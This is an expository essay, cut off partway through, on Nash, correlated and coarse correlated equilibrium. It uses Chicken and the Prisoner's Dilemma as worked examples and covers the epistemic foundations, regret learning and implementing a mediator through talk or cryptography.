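# Nash and correlated equilibrium as benchmarks, and how agents that play through programs can exceed them

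## What are Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. A shop's best price, for example, depends on what the shop across the road charges. In an equilibrium, no one has a reason to act differently, given how the others are acting. Two kinds of equilibrium are the usual benchmarks for games that people play once. John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) defined Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently of one another. Robert Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974) extended the idea to correlated equilibrium, in which players receive private signals before they choose, and one player's signal may carry information about another's. Players who act through programs that can read one another can reach outcomes that neither definition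 allows.

### The parts of a game

A game consists of players, the actions available to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, two players have three actions each, which makes nine combinations, and a win can be scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Payoffs include everything a player cares about, so if a player hates to see the other side suffer, their payoffs already reflect that. When chance is involved, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. Each player chooses an action before learning what the others chose.

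Two games serve as examples throughout. The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each can cooperate by staying silent, which helps the other, or defect by betraying the other. In each cell of the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
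| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, two drivers race toward each other and each must swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins. If neither swerves, they crash. The payoffs below are from *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987).

| Chicken | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
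| **Go straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

One action strictly dominates another if it gives its player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since it yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Chicken has no dominated action, because going straight is better against a driver who swerves (7 rather than 6) and swerving is better against one who goes straight (2 rather than 0).

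A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because it raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. In Chicken, moving from one driver swerving to both swerving raises the total payoff from 9 to 12, but it is not a Pareto improvement because the payoff of the driver who was going straight drops from 7 to 6.

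Players may also randomize. A pure strategy is a single action taken with certainty, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the player's own actions, such as "swerve with probability 2/3". If two drivers both use that mixed strategy and randomize independently, the probabilities multiply, so both swerve with probability 4/9, only one swerves with probability 4/9 (2/9 for each driver), and they crash with probability 1/9.

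Those four numbers make up a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of actions. Every pair of mixed strategies produces a joint distribution, but many joint distributions can't be produced this way. Suppose both drivers see the same fair coin toss and agree that on heads the first goes straight and the second swerves, and on tails the reverse. They never crash, and each gets 4.5 on average. They can't achieve this by randomizing independently, because if each sometimes goes straight, sometimes both will. Aumann described mixing as a special case of correlation because in both cases the players act on random events they observe, and with mixed strategies those observations happen to be independent.

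The minimax value is the lowest payoff the other players can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the opponent's harshest action is to defect, and the best reply is to defect too. In Chicken it is 2, because the opponent's harshest action is to go straight, and the best reply is to swerve. The opponent cannot lower the value in either game by randomizing, because any chance of a milder action only gives the player more. With three or more players, the value can also depend on whether the opponents can coordinate their random choices.

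### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Write sᵢ for player i's mixed strategy, s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every other mixed strategy rᵢ that player i could use,

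uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Nash's 1950 note stated the same condition in terms of countering. One set of strategies, with one strategy for each player, counters a second set if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a set of strategies that counters itself.

The formula compares each player's payoff only with what that player could get by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, so two players might still both gain by changing together. The inequality is also weak, so a player may have other strategies that do equally well, but none that do better.

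The weak inequality makes mixed strategies possible in equilibrium. Nash (1951) noted in *Non-Cooperative Games* that a mixed strategy can be optimal only if every action it uses is itself a best reply to the other players' strategies. If one of those actions had a lower expected payoff than another, the player could gain by shifting probability away from it. A player who randomizes in equilibrium is therefore indifferent between the actions they use.

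Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies. The idea of the 1951 proof is to take any set of mixed strategies and adjust it, moving each player's probability toward the actions that would beat that player's current average. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some set of strategies comes out of it unchanged. No action can then beat its player's average, and that is the equilibrium condition. (The 1950 argument was shorter and used a more general fixed-point theorem, Kakutani's.)

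No equilibrium can use a strictly dominated strategy, because a player would always do better by switching to the strategy that dominates it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection strictly dominates cooperation, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It gives each player a payoff of 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

Chicken has two pure equilibria, with payoffs (7, 2) and (2, 7). In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The driver going straight would drop from 7 to 6 by swerving, and the one swerving would drop from 2 to 0 by going straight. The other two outcomes are not equilibria. If both drivers swerve, either can gain by going straight, getting 7 instead of 6. If both go straight, either can gain by swerving, getting 2 instead of 0.

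For a mixed equilibrium, let q be the probability that the other driver swerves. The expected payoff is then 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q from swerving and 7q from going straight. These are equal when q = 2/3, where both are 14/3, or about 4.67. A driver will randomize only when indifferent between the two, so the other driver must swerve with probability 2/3. The other driver is then randomizing too, so the first must also swerve with probability 2/3. This is the only remaining equilibrium, and in it each driver has an expected payoff of 14/3 and the two crash with probability 1/9.

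With or without a mediator, a driver should go straight if they think the probability that the other will swerve is above 2/3, and swerve if they think it is below 2/3. At exactly 2/3, both actions are equally good.

### A mediator who can only recommend

Nash's 1951 paper assumes that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with anyone. Correlated equilibrium relaxes this assumption by adding a mediator, who draws a combination of actions at random from a distribution that all the players know, then privately tells each player only their own action. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) describes the mediator as a party who "can recommend behavior but can not enforce it". The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player does best to follow whatever recommendation they receive, assuming that the others follow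 theirs.

A recommendation differs from ordinary randomizing because it gives a player information about what the other player was told. Suppose the mediator in Chicken gives probability 1/3 to each of the three outcomes other than the crash. A driver who hears "go straight" can infer that the other driver was told to swerve, since the mediator never recommends a crash. A driver who hears "swerve" can infer only that the other driver is equally likely to have heard either recommendation.

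The mediator is a convenient way to explain the idea, but Aumann's original paper has no explicit one. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, a retrospective on that paper, go through one of its examples, where the players observe chance events instead. A device produces A, B or C, each with probability 1/3. Player 1 learns only whether the output was A, and player 2 only whether it was C. Each player has three actions, and deleting the middle one for both leaves Chicken with the payoffs given above. Player 1 plays the equivalent of going straight if the output was A, and the equivalent of swerving otherwise. Player 2 does the same with C. The payoffs are (7, 2) after A, (6, 6) after B and (2, 7) after C, for an average of 5 each.

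The extra action is there so that the device gives both players more than any Nash equilibrium does. In plain Chicken, a driver can get 7 in one of the pure equilibria, which is more than the device's average of 5. In the larger game, the lopsided outcomes are no longer equilibria, because the player who was getting 2 can switch to the middle action and get 3. The best Nash equilibrium of that game gives each player 14/3, and both get more with the device. Forges and Ray also point out that the name "correlated equilibrium" comes from a 1974 paper by Rosenthal, and that Aumann's paper of the same year did not yet show that private recommendations are enough to describe every such equilibrium.

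That result gives the definition its most practical form. Let p be the distribution from which the mediator draws. For every player i, every action aᵢ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative bᵢ, the following has to hold:

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of the other players and the sum runs over all their combinations. The bracket is what player i gains by obeying rather than playing bᵢ when the others do a₋ᵢ, and p weights each case by how often it arises together with the recommendation aᵢ. Strictly speaking, a player who has just heard aᵢ should use conditional probabilities, which one gets by dividing each p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) by the total probability of hearing aᵢ. Dividing every term by the same positive number does not change the sign of the sum, so the division can go. If the mediator never recommends aᵢ, the condition reduces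 to 0 ≥ 0. A game with two players and two actions each has four of these inequalities in all.

Because these conditions are linear in p, using a public coin to choose between any two correlated equilibria gives another correlated equilibrium. Nash equilibrium lacks this property. In the Chicken example described earlier, the shared coin chooses between the two pure Nash equilibria, and a driver who sees the result has no reason to depart from the chosen equilibrium.

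Signals might contain more than a recommended action. A driver might learn the weather, or the whole output of the device. Aumann showed in 1987 that this extra information does not change the set of distributions that players can sustain, and credited a conversation with Lloyd Shapley for making the point clear. If an action is best for a player after each of several detailed messages, it is also best on average over those messages. So a mediator could replace all of them with an instruction to take that action, and the player would still obey.

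The converse fails, which is why the recommendations have to be private. Suppose the drivers could see the full draw of the mediator who puts equal weight on the three outcomes without a crash. Whenever the draw was "both swerve", each driver would know that the other was about to swerve, and would go straight to get 7 instead of 6. The scheme works only if a driver told to swerve doesn't know whether the other was told to swerve or to go straight.

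### Why every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium

A mediator can implement any Nash equilibrium by drawing each player's action independently from that player's equilibrium mixed strategy and telling each player only their own action. Because the draws are independent, a player who is told to swerve learns nothing new about what the opponent will do. Swerving is still a best reply, since a Nash equilibrium only uses actions that are best replies to the other players' strategies, so the player has no reason to deviate.

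The inequalities lead to the same conclusion. When p is a product of separate mixed strategies, the probability sᵢ(aᵢ) that player i uses aᵢ comes out of the sum as a common factor, and the condition becomes

sᵢ(aᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

If player i never uses aᵢ, the first factor is zero. If player i does use it, aᵢ is a best reply and the bracket cannot be negative. Conversely, a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are statistically independent is a Nash equilibrium, so the two definitions differ only in whether they require independence. Because every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, Nash's existence theorem covers both. Forges and Ray mention that Hart and Schmeidler, and separately Nau and McCardle, later proved the existence of correlated equilibrium directly, using only the theory of linear inequalities.

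### The correlated equilibria of Chicken

Chicken is small enough to work out completely, starting with the symmetric distributions, which treat the two drivers alike. Let c be the probability of a crash, w the probability that both drivers swerve, and t the probability of each of the two outcomes where only one swerves, so that c + w + 2t = 1.

When a driver hears "go straight", the other driver is either swerving (probability t) or also going straight (probability c). Going straight is worthwhile only if the other swerves at least two times in three, so t must be at least 2c. When a driver hears "swerve", the other is either swerving too (probability w) or going straight (probability t). Swerving is worthwhile only if the other swerves at most two times in three, so w must be at most 2t. The remaining two inequalities, for the other driver, are the same.

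Replacing t with (1 − c − w)/2 gives the conditions in the form that Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev (2017), in *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell*, derived for this very game:

5c + w ≤ 1 (a driver told to go straight obeys),

c + 2w ≤ 1 (a driver told to swerve obeys).

A driver gets 6 when both swerve, 7 when only the other driver swerves, and 2 when only they swerve, so each driver's expected payoff is 6w + 9t. This equals 1.5 × (3 − 3c + w), which falls as crashes become more likely and rises as double swerves do.

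Putting equal weight on the three outcomes other than the crash gives c = 0 and w = t = 1/3, and each driver's expected payoff is 5. Both conditions hold strictly. A driver who hears "go straight" gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying gives an expected payoff of 4, the average of 6 and 2, while going straight gives 3.5. Aumann used this distribution to show that correlation can do more than switch between Nash equilibria. A public lottery over the three Nash equilibria that gives both drivers the same expected payoff can give each at most 14/3, which is less than the 5 they get here.

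The room to spare suggests that the mediator can do better by recommending the double swerve more often. With no crashes, the second condition allows w to rise to 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each lone swerve. Each driver now gets 5.25 on average. This is the best symmetric correlated equilibrium, and the condition on a driver told to swerve binds, meaning that it holds with equality. Such a driver believes that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, so swerving and going straight both have an expected payoff of 14/3. A driver told to go straight still strictly prefers to obey, because going straight gives 7 and swerving gives 6.

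If the mediator recommends the double swerve any more often, a driver told to swerve will do better by going straight. With probability 0.6 on the double swerve and 0.2 on each lone swerve, the drivers would average 5.4 if they obeyed. But a driver told to swerve would expect the other to swerve three times in four, and would get 5.25 by going straight and only 5 by swerving. The mediator has to keep recommending lone swerves, even though they bring the pair a total of 9 instead of 12, because a driver will obey "swerve" only if the other driver is likely enough to go straight.

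The payoffs determine how much of this danger the mediator needs. Forges and Ray give a general formula for the best distribution in games of this type. The probability of each lone swerve is the temptation (what a driver gains by going straight when the other swerves) divided by the sum of twice the temptation and the loss from crashing rather than swerving alone. Here the temptation is 7 − 6 = 1 and the loss is 2 − 0 = 2, so the probability is 1/(2 + 2) = 1/4. A worse crash would let the mediator recommend the double swerve more often. If the payoff from crashing were −8, each lone swerve would need a probability of only 1/12, the mediator could recommend the double swerve five times in six, and the drivers would get 5.75 each on average without ever crashing.

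Correlated equilibria can also be bad. The worst symmetric one sets w to zero and raises the probability of a crash to 1/5, the most that the first condition allows. Each of the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves then has probability 2/5, and each driver's expected payoff is 3.6. The binding condition this time is the one on a driver told to go straight, who believes that the other will swerve with probability 2/3 and expects 14/3 from either action. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will go straight, and so gets 2 by swerving rather than 0 by going straight. Although the mediator sends them into a crash one time in five, neither driver can do better by disobeying if the other obeys. If the mediator raised the probability of a crash to 1/4, a driver told to go straight would do better by swerving, with an expected payoff of 4.4 rather than 4.2.

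The table lists these distributions alongside the earlier ones. Its last two columns give the probability that the other driver will swerve, given the recommendation a driver has just heard. For that driver to have no incentive to deviate, this probability must be at least 2/3 after a recommendation to go straight and at most 2/3 after a recommendation to swerve.

| Distribution | Crash | Both swerve | Each lone swerve | Payoff to each | Other swerves, if told "straight" | Other swerves, if told "swerve" |
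|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best symmetric | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5.25 | 1 | 2/3 (binds) |
| Equal weights | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 1/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 4.67 | 2/3 (binds) | 2/3 (binds) |
| Shared fair coin | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Worst symmetric | 1/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 3.6 | 2/3 (binds) | 0 |

The mixed Nash equilibrium is the only one of these in which both conditions bind. The driver learns nothing about the other's move from a recommendation, so the driver's belief is 2/3 whatever the mediator says, and the driver is indifferent between the two moves. (Amir and colleagues print this equilibrium's payoff as 4⅓, apparently a slip for 4⅔.) Correlation raises payoffs by making the driver's belief depend on the recommendation. In the best equilibrium, a driver told to go straight knows that the road will be clear, so there are no crashes.

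A mediator who favored one driver would not achieve a higher total either. If a coin flip decides whether the drivers swap roles in a lopsided correlated equilibrium, the result is a symmetric correlated equilibrium with the same total payoff, and all symmetric ones have totals between 7.2 and 10.5. Calvó-Armengol showed in *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games* that the full set in games like Chicken is a solid with five corners. With these payoffs, the corners are the three Nash equilibria and the best and worst symmetric correlated equilibria, and every other correlated equilibrium is a weighted average of the five. Duffy and Feltovich (2008) tested both extremes in the laboratory by having people play Chicken with "good" recommendations, which paid more than any symmetric average of Nash payoffs, and with "bad" ones, which paid less than any Nash equilibrium.

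### Agreeing before the recommendation arrives

In a correlated equilibrium, a player can still decide not to follow the mediator's recommendation after hearing it. In 1978, Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed a weaker requirement, now called coarse correlated equilibrium, in which each player must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation. A player who commits carries out whatever the mediator recommends, while a player who doesn't commit chooses an action without any information about the draw.

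Forges and Ray reproduce an example in which both players gain by committing in advance to follow a mediator. Each player has three actions, and repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones leaves a single outcome, which pays 3 to each and is the only correlated equilibrium. The mediator instead chooses with equal probability among three combinations that pay (3, 3), (7, 2) and (2, 7). A player who commits expects 4, while one who stays out when the other commits can expect at most 8/3. So both commit, and both do better than in the correlated equilibrium. Without the commitment the plan would fail, because a player who heard the recommendation that leads to a payoff of 2 could switch to another action and get 4.

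When each player has only two actions, the two requirements are equivalent. A player who ignores the mediator and always goes straight differs from an obedient one only when the mediator would have recommended "swerve", so staying out is the same as disobeying that recommendation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, therefore, signing up in advance allows no outcomes beyond those that correlated equilibrium allows.

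## Why did these two become the benchmarks for strategic play?

Defining a stable point doesn't explain why players would reach it. Nash offered two explanations in his 1950 doctoral thesis. Perfectly rational players might work out what to expect of one another, or large populations of ordinary players might settle into an equilibrium through long experience, without anyone analyzing the game. Later writers turned both ideas into theorems and added arguments about agreements, conversation and computation. These arguments rest on different premises, and several make a better case for correlated equilibrium than for Nash equilibrium.

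### Agreements that nobody enforces

Suppose the players can agree on a plan beforehand, but nothing enforces the agreement. Each then chooses alone, caring only about their own payoff and expecting the others to follow the plan. If one player would gain by departing from it, that player will depart, and the others can foresee this. So a plan can hold only if it is an equilibrium. It must be a Nash equilibrium if the players act independently, and a correlated equilibrium if the plan includes private signals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can promise to cooperate, but each would then get 5 rather than 3 by defecting.

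A textbook that tells everyone how to play a game must also recommend an equilibrium. Otherwise, some reader who expects the others to follow the book would have a reason to ignore it.

The argument runs in one direction only. It shows that an unenforced agreement fails when somebody gains by breaking it, and leaves open whether every agreement on an equilibrium will hold. Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that some will not, using a game like this one:

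| Aumann's 1990 example | Other takes the risk | Other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the risk** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Play safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both taking the risk is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both playing safe. Taking the risk is worthwhile only if the other player does so with probability at least 7/8, so a wary player will play safe. Both players would rather take the risk together and get 9 each than play safe together and get 7. But Aumann argued that agreeing beforehand to take the risk gives no evidence about what either player will do. A player who secretly intends to play safe still wants the other to take the risk, because they then get 8 instead of 7, so they would agree to the plan just as readily as someone who meant to keep it.

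When two motorists are choosing a side of the road, one who plans to drive on the left wants the other to do the same, so an announcement of that plan is believable. Chicken is more like Aumann's example, because each driver wants the other to swerve regardless of what they plan to do themselves.

Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument in 2000 with laboratory experiments on games like this. When players sent a message before choosing an action, pairs mostly reached the outcome that was better for both, which they seldom did without messages. Messages worked less well when the sender had already chosen. People therefore seem to trust announcements more than Aumann's reasoning allows, at least when the speaker has yet to act. Such trust does not make an agreement to cooperate self-enforcing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who fully believes the other's promise still gains by defecting.

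### What rational players believe

Agreements are one source of expectations about other players. In his 1987 paper, which is also the source of the Chicken payoffs, Aumann did without agreements. He asked what follows if every player is rational in the Bayesian sense, meaning that they choose whatever maximizes their expected payoff given their beliefs.

Each possible state of the world in the model describes everything relevant, including what each player does and knows. Players know their own actions but may be unsure about the rest. The two substantive assumptions are that each player's action is optimal in every state given that player's information, and that the players share a common prior, a single probability distribution over states that each has updated on private information. The theorem is that the distribution of the players' actions under this prior is then a correlated equilibrium.

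The proof uses the same averaging as Aumann's result about extra information in a mediator's messages. Swerving is optimal in every state in which a driver swerves, so it is also optimal on average across those states, which is the obedience condition for a driver told to swerve. The theorem doesn't require a mediator, because whatever the players have learned replaces the mediator's messages.

Without the common prior, the conclusion fails. Suppose each driver is certain that the other will swerve. Both go straight, which is rational given their beliefs, and they crash every time, although a correlated equilibrium of this game allows a crash at most one time in five. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel showed in 1987 that if the players' rationality is common knowledge but they need not share a prior, the only actions ruled out are those removed by repeatedly deleting actions that are never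 a best reply, which in Chicken removes none.

Faruk Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) attacked this assumption by questioning what the prior represents. On one reading, it describes a real earlier time, when the players held identical beliefs and had not yet received their separate information. The assumption then has a clear meaning, but the theorem applies only to players with that sort of shared past. On another reading, the states just represent what the players believe now about the actions and about one another's beliefs, so there was never a time when they held the prior in common. The statistician Leonard Savage's subjective theory of probability, which Aumann invoked, requires each person's beliefs to be coherent but not to be consistent with other people's.

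Aumann defended the assumption in a reply in the same issue. Work by Stephen Morris, Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg gives it a meaning that doesn't depend on an earlier stage. With finitely many states, players' beliefs can come from a common prior exactly when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that every player expects to win. The two drivers who always crash fail this test, since each would bet the other at even odds on who is about to swerve. The assumption is therefore testable, but Gul's objection that rationality doesn't require it seems right. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, rational players defect with or without a common prior, because defecting is optimal whatever a player believes about the other's action.

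Nash equilibrium needs different assumptions, which Aumann and Brandenburger set out in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995). A player's conjecture is the probability distribution they assign to the other players' actions. In a two-player game, if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

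To see why, suppose the first driver thinks the second might swerve or might go straight. The first knows that the second is rational, so both of the second's actions must be best replies to the second's conjecture. That is possible only if the second expects the first to swerve with probability 2/3. If the second is also unsure, the same reasoning shows that the first expects the second to swerve with probability 2/3, and the two conjectures form the mixed Nash equilibrium. The theorem describes what the drivers expect, not what they will do, so both might go straight without either having made a mistake.

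The conditions are stronger with three or more players, because two players may disagree about a third, or one may suspect that the other two are acting on related information. To exclude these possibilities, Aumann and Brandenburger assumed a common prior and conjectures that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Gul's objection therefore applies to this theorem too. Even with two players, each must know the other's conjecture, which is a strong requirement that players can rarely meet by reasoning alone. In Chicken, three pairs of conjectures would satisfy the conditions, and the drivers can't tell from the payoffs which pair they hold.

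### Learning from regret

Players might learn from experience what they can't work out by reasoning. Suppose they play the same game many times and adjust as they go, using only their own payoffs and a record of past moves. Learning theorists measure how well a player has done by regret, which is how much more the player would have earned per round, on average, by following some simple alternative while everyone else's moves stayed the same.

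External regret compares the player's record with a single fixed action, such as going straight in every round. Internal regret compares it with a substitution, such as going straight only in the rounds where the player swerved. Play has no regret of a given kind if no alternative of that kind would have produced an average gain that persists as the number of rounds grows.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell gave a rule for driving internal regret to zero in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000). They called it regret matching. A player usually repeats their last action, and switches to another with a probability proportional to their regret at not having used that other action instead. Suppose a driver has played ten rounds of Chicken, most recently swerving, with these results:

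| Outcome | Rounds | Payoff received | Payoff from the driver's other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerved | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Only this driver swerved | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only this driver went straight | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Both went straight | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Going straight in place of each swerve would have gained the driver 1 in each of five rounds and lost 2 in another, for a net gain of 3. Averaged over the ten rounds, the regret is 3/10 = 0.3. The rule divides the regret by a constant large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating the last action. With a constant of 15, the driver goes straight in round eleven with probability 0.3/15 = 0.02 and otherwise swerves again.

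Suppose the driver swerves and the other driver does too. The total rises to 4, the regret to 4/11, or about 0.36, and the probability of switching to about 0.024. If the other driver had gone straight instead, the total would have dropped to 1 and the probability to about 0.006. The reverse substitution, swerving whenever the driver went straight, would have lost 1 in each of three rounds and gained 2 in one. Its total is -1, so a driver who had just gone straight would have done so again.

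If every player follows this rule, the frequencies of the action combinations converge to the set of correlated equilibria. Regret and equilibrium are linked by definition. Let p(a) be the share of rounds in which the combination a occurred. Player i's regret at not replacing aᵢ with bᵢ is then the sum in the obedience condition for correlated equilibrium with its sign reversed, so the condition holds when none of these regrets is positive. Players with no internal regret have therefore produced a correlated equilibrium, even if they don't know the concept, and their shared history takes the place of the mediator. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had already shown in 1997 that play also converges to this set when players best-respond to calibrated forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, the other driver swerves on about 70 percent of the occasions when the forecast was 70 percent.

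A simpler form of regret matching takes care of external regret, and a few lines show why it works. Let Rₖ be the total gain, so far, from having always played action k, counting negative totals as zero, and let S be the sum of these numbers. When S is positive, the player chooses each action k with probability Rₖ/S. Whatever the others then do, write u(k) for the payoff that action k would bring. The player's expected payoff is Σ Rₖu(k)/S, and the expected change in the regret for k is u(k) minus that amount. Multiply each change by Rₖ and add them up, and the result is

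Σ Rₖu(k) − S × Σ Rₖu(k)/S = 0.

Geometrically, the expected change in regret is at right angles to the regret already built up. Steps at right angles to the line from the origin increase the distance from it only slowly, so after T rounds total regret is of the order of √T, and average regret shrinks like 1/√T.

Play without external regret converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In the notation used above, a distribution p is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every fixed action bᵢ,

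Σ p(a) × uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ p(a) × uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over all combinations of actions. The left side is what the player gets by committing to the mediator in advance, and the right side is what they get by staying out and playing bᵢ. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, trace the idea to two separate sources. James Hannan arrived at it in 1957 through the study of regret, while Moulin and Vial wanted to enlarge the set of outcomes that a mediator could bring about.

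Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between external and internal regret. One of the distributions that Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg discuss puts probability 1/3 on each of the three ties. Two players produce it if they both play rock, then both paper, then both scissors, and keep repeating this cycle. Each averages 0. Always playing any single move against the same opponent moves would also have averaged 0, with one win, one loss and one tie in every three rounds, so neither player has external regret. But a player who replaced every rock with paper would have won a third of all rounds and tied the rest, so each player has an internal regret of 1/3. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

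In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both kinds of learning lead to mutual defection. In any round where a player cooperated, defecting would have earned them 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. Their external regret is therefore at least the share of rounds in which they cooperated, so it can approach zero only if that share does.

Ordinary regret is calculated as if the other players would have made the same moves had one acted differently. Take two people who both use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. They cooperate forever and get 3 per round. Each has an external regret of 2 per round, since always defecting would have earned 5 per round against the other's unbroken cooperation. But a player who had actually switched to permanent defection would have got 5 once and 1 in every later round. In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and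 Ambuj Tewari proposed a measure called policy regret that counts such reactions. Ordinary regret is a sensible guide when a player's opponents change from round to round or don't respond, but it is misleading when the same opponents respond to the player's moves.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg make the same assumption explicit for mediators. Coarse correlated equilibrium assumes a mediator who cannot react when a player opts out. They compare this with a mediator who can turn all the other players against whoever opts out. The second mediator can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee against hostile play, including mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

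Learning gives Nash equilibrium much weaker support. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that a broad class of adjustment rules cannot lead to Nash equilibrium in all games if each player's rule ignores the other players' payoffs. Rules with some memory and random experimentation can reach it, but the process is close to trial and error and may take an extremely long time. Even for correlated equilibrium, the theorems show only that the frequencies of play approach the set of equilibria. Those frequencies may keep changing within the set, and the equilibrium that emerges may be a poor one.

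### Replacing the mediator with conversation

Players left to themselves have no mediator whom they all trust to make a secret draw, so correlated equilibrium would be an odd benchmark for them if it required one. Much of the literature has therefore tried to replace the mediator with talk among the players before the game.

Some correlation is easy to arrange. Suppose two drivers want a fair coin toss but don't trust each other to toss it. They can agree to each announce 0 or 1 at the same moment, with the first driver going straight if the numbers match and the second going straight if they don't. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't bias the result. This gives them the shared coin, with an average payoff of 4.5 for each driver.

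Private recommendations are harder for two players to produce by talking. Each message depends only on the sender's own coin flips and the conversation so far, so once the conversation ends, one player's remaining private information reveals nothing more about the other's. Their actions are therefore independent given the conversation, and if neither wants to deviate, they must be playing a Nash equilibrium. This means talk alone gives them only public lotteries over Nash equilibria. In Chicken, drivers with equal expected payoffs can get at most 14/3 each by talking, compared with 5.25 with a mediator.

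Reproducing a correlated equilibrium by exchanging messages is easier with more players, because some can prepare a scrambled random draw and pass its pieces to others. If a piece is sent by two routes, the recipient can detect a lie by comparing the copies. Imre Bárány proved in 1992 that four or more players can reproduce any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers, provided they can check the record of earlier messages. Dino Gerardi showed in 2004 that five or more players don't need to check the record.

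*Correlation Without Mediation* (Ben-Porath, 1998) replaces the requirement on the number of players with conditions on the payoffs. For each player, the game must have two Nash equilibria that give that player different payoffs. The correlated equilibrium must again have rational probabilities, and it must give each player more than their worst Nash equilibrium does. The players can then approximate its distribution as closely as desired through a procedure before the game that does not itself affect payoffs. They do so in a sequential equilibrium, which requires their threats to be credible at every stage.

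Two players need more than talk to carry out the procedure, but sealed envelopes are enough. In Chicken, the best symmetric correlated equilibrium needs a set of four cards, two for both drivers swerving and one for each driver swerving alone. Each card has two separately sealed halves, one for each driver. The first driver prepares ten such sets. The second opens and checks nine at random, then shuffles the tenth and draws a card, and each driver reads only their own half. If the second driver finds a rigged set, they go straight and the cheat swerves, which is a Nash equilibrium that gives the cheat a payoff of 2. Rigging one set therefore yields at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5 on average, far less than the 5.25 from honesty. The example shows why each condition is needed. The probabilities have to be rational so that a finite pack of cards can represent them, and there has to be a bad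 Nash equilibrium to use as punishment.

Cryptography can replace the envelopes. In 2000, Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed how two players can carry out the mediator's draw by exchanging encrypted messages, assuming neither has enough computing power to break the encryption. So correlated equilibrium fairly describes what players can do on their own, though two players need envelopes or encryption. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't meet Ben-Porath's conditions because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. This doesn't matter, since mutual defection is also its only correlated equilibrium.

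### Finding an equilibrium

The computer scientist Kamal Jain is often credited with the remark that if a laptop cannot find an equilibrium, the market can't either. It is hard to believe that players will find an equilibrium that no feasible computation can. Correlated equilibrium has the stronger case here too, because it is easier to compute than Nash equilibrium.

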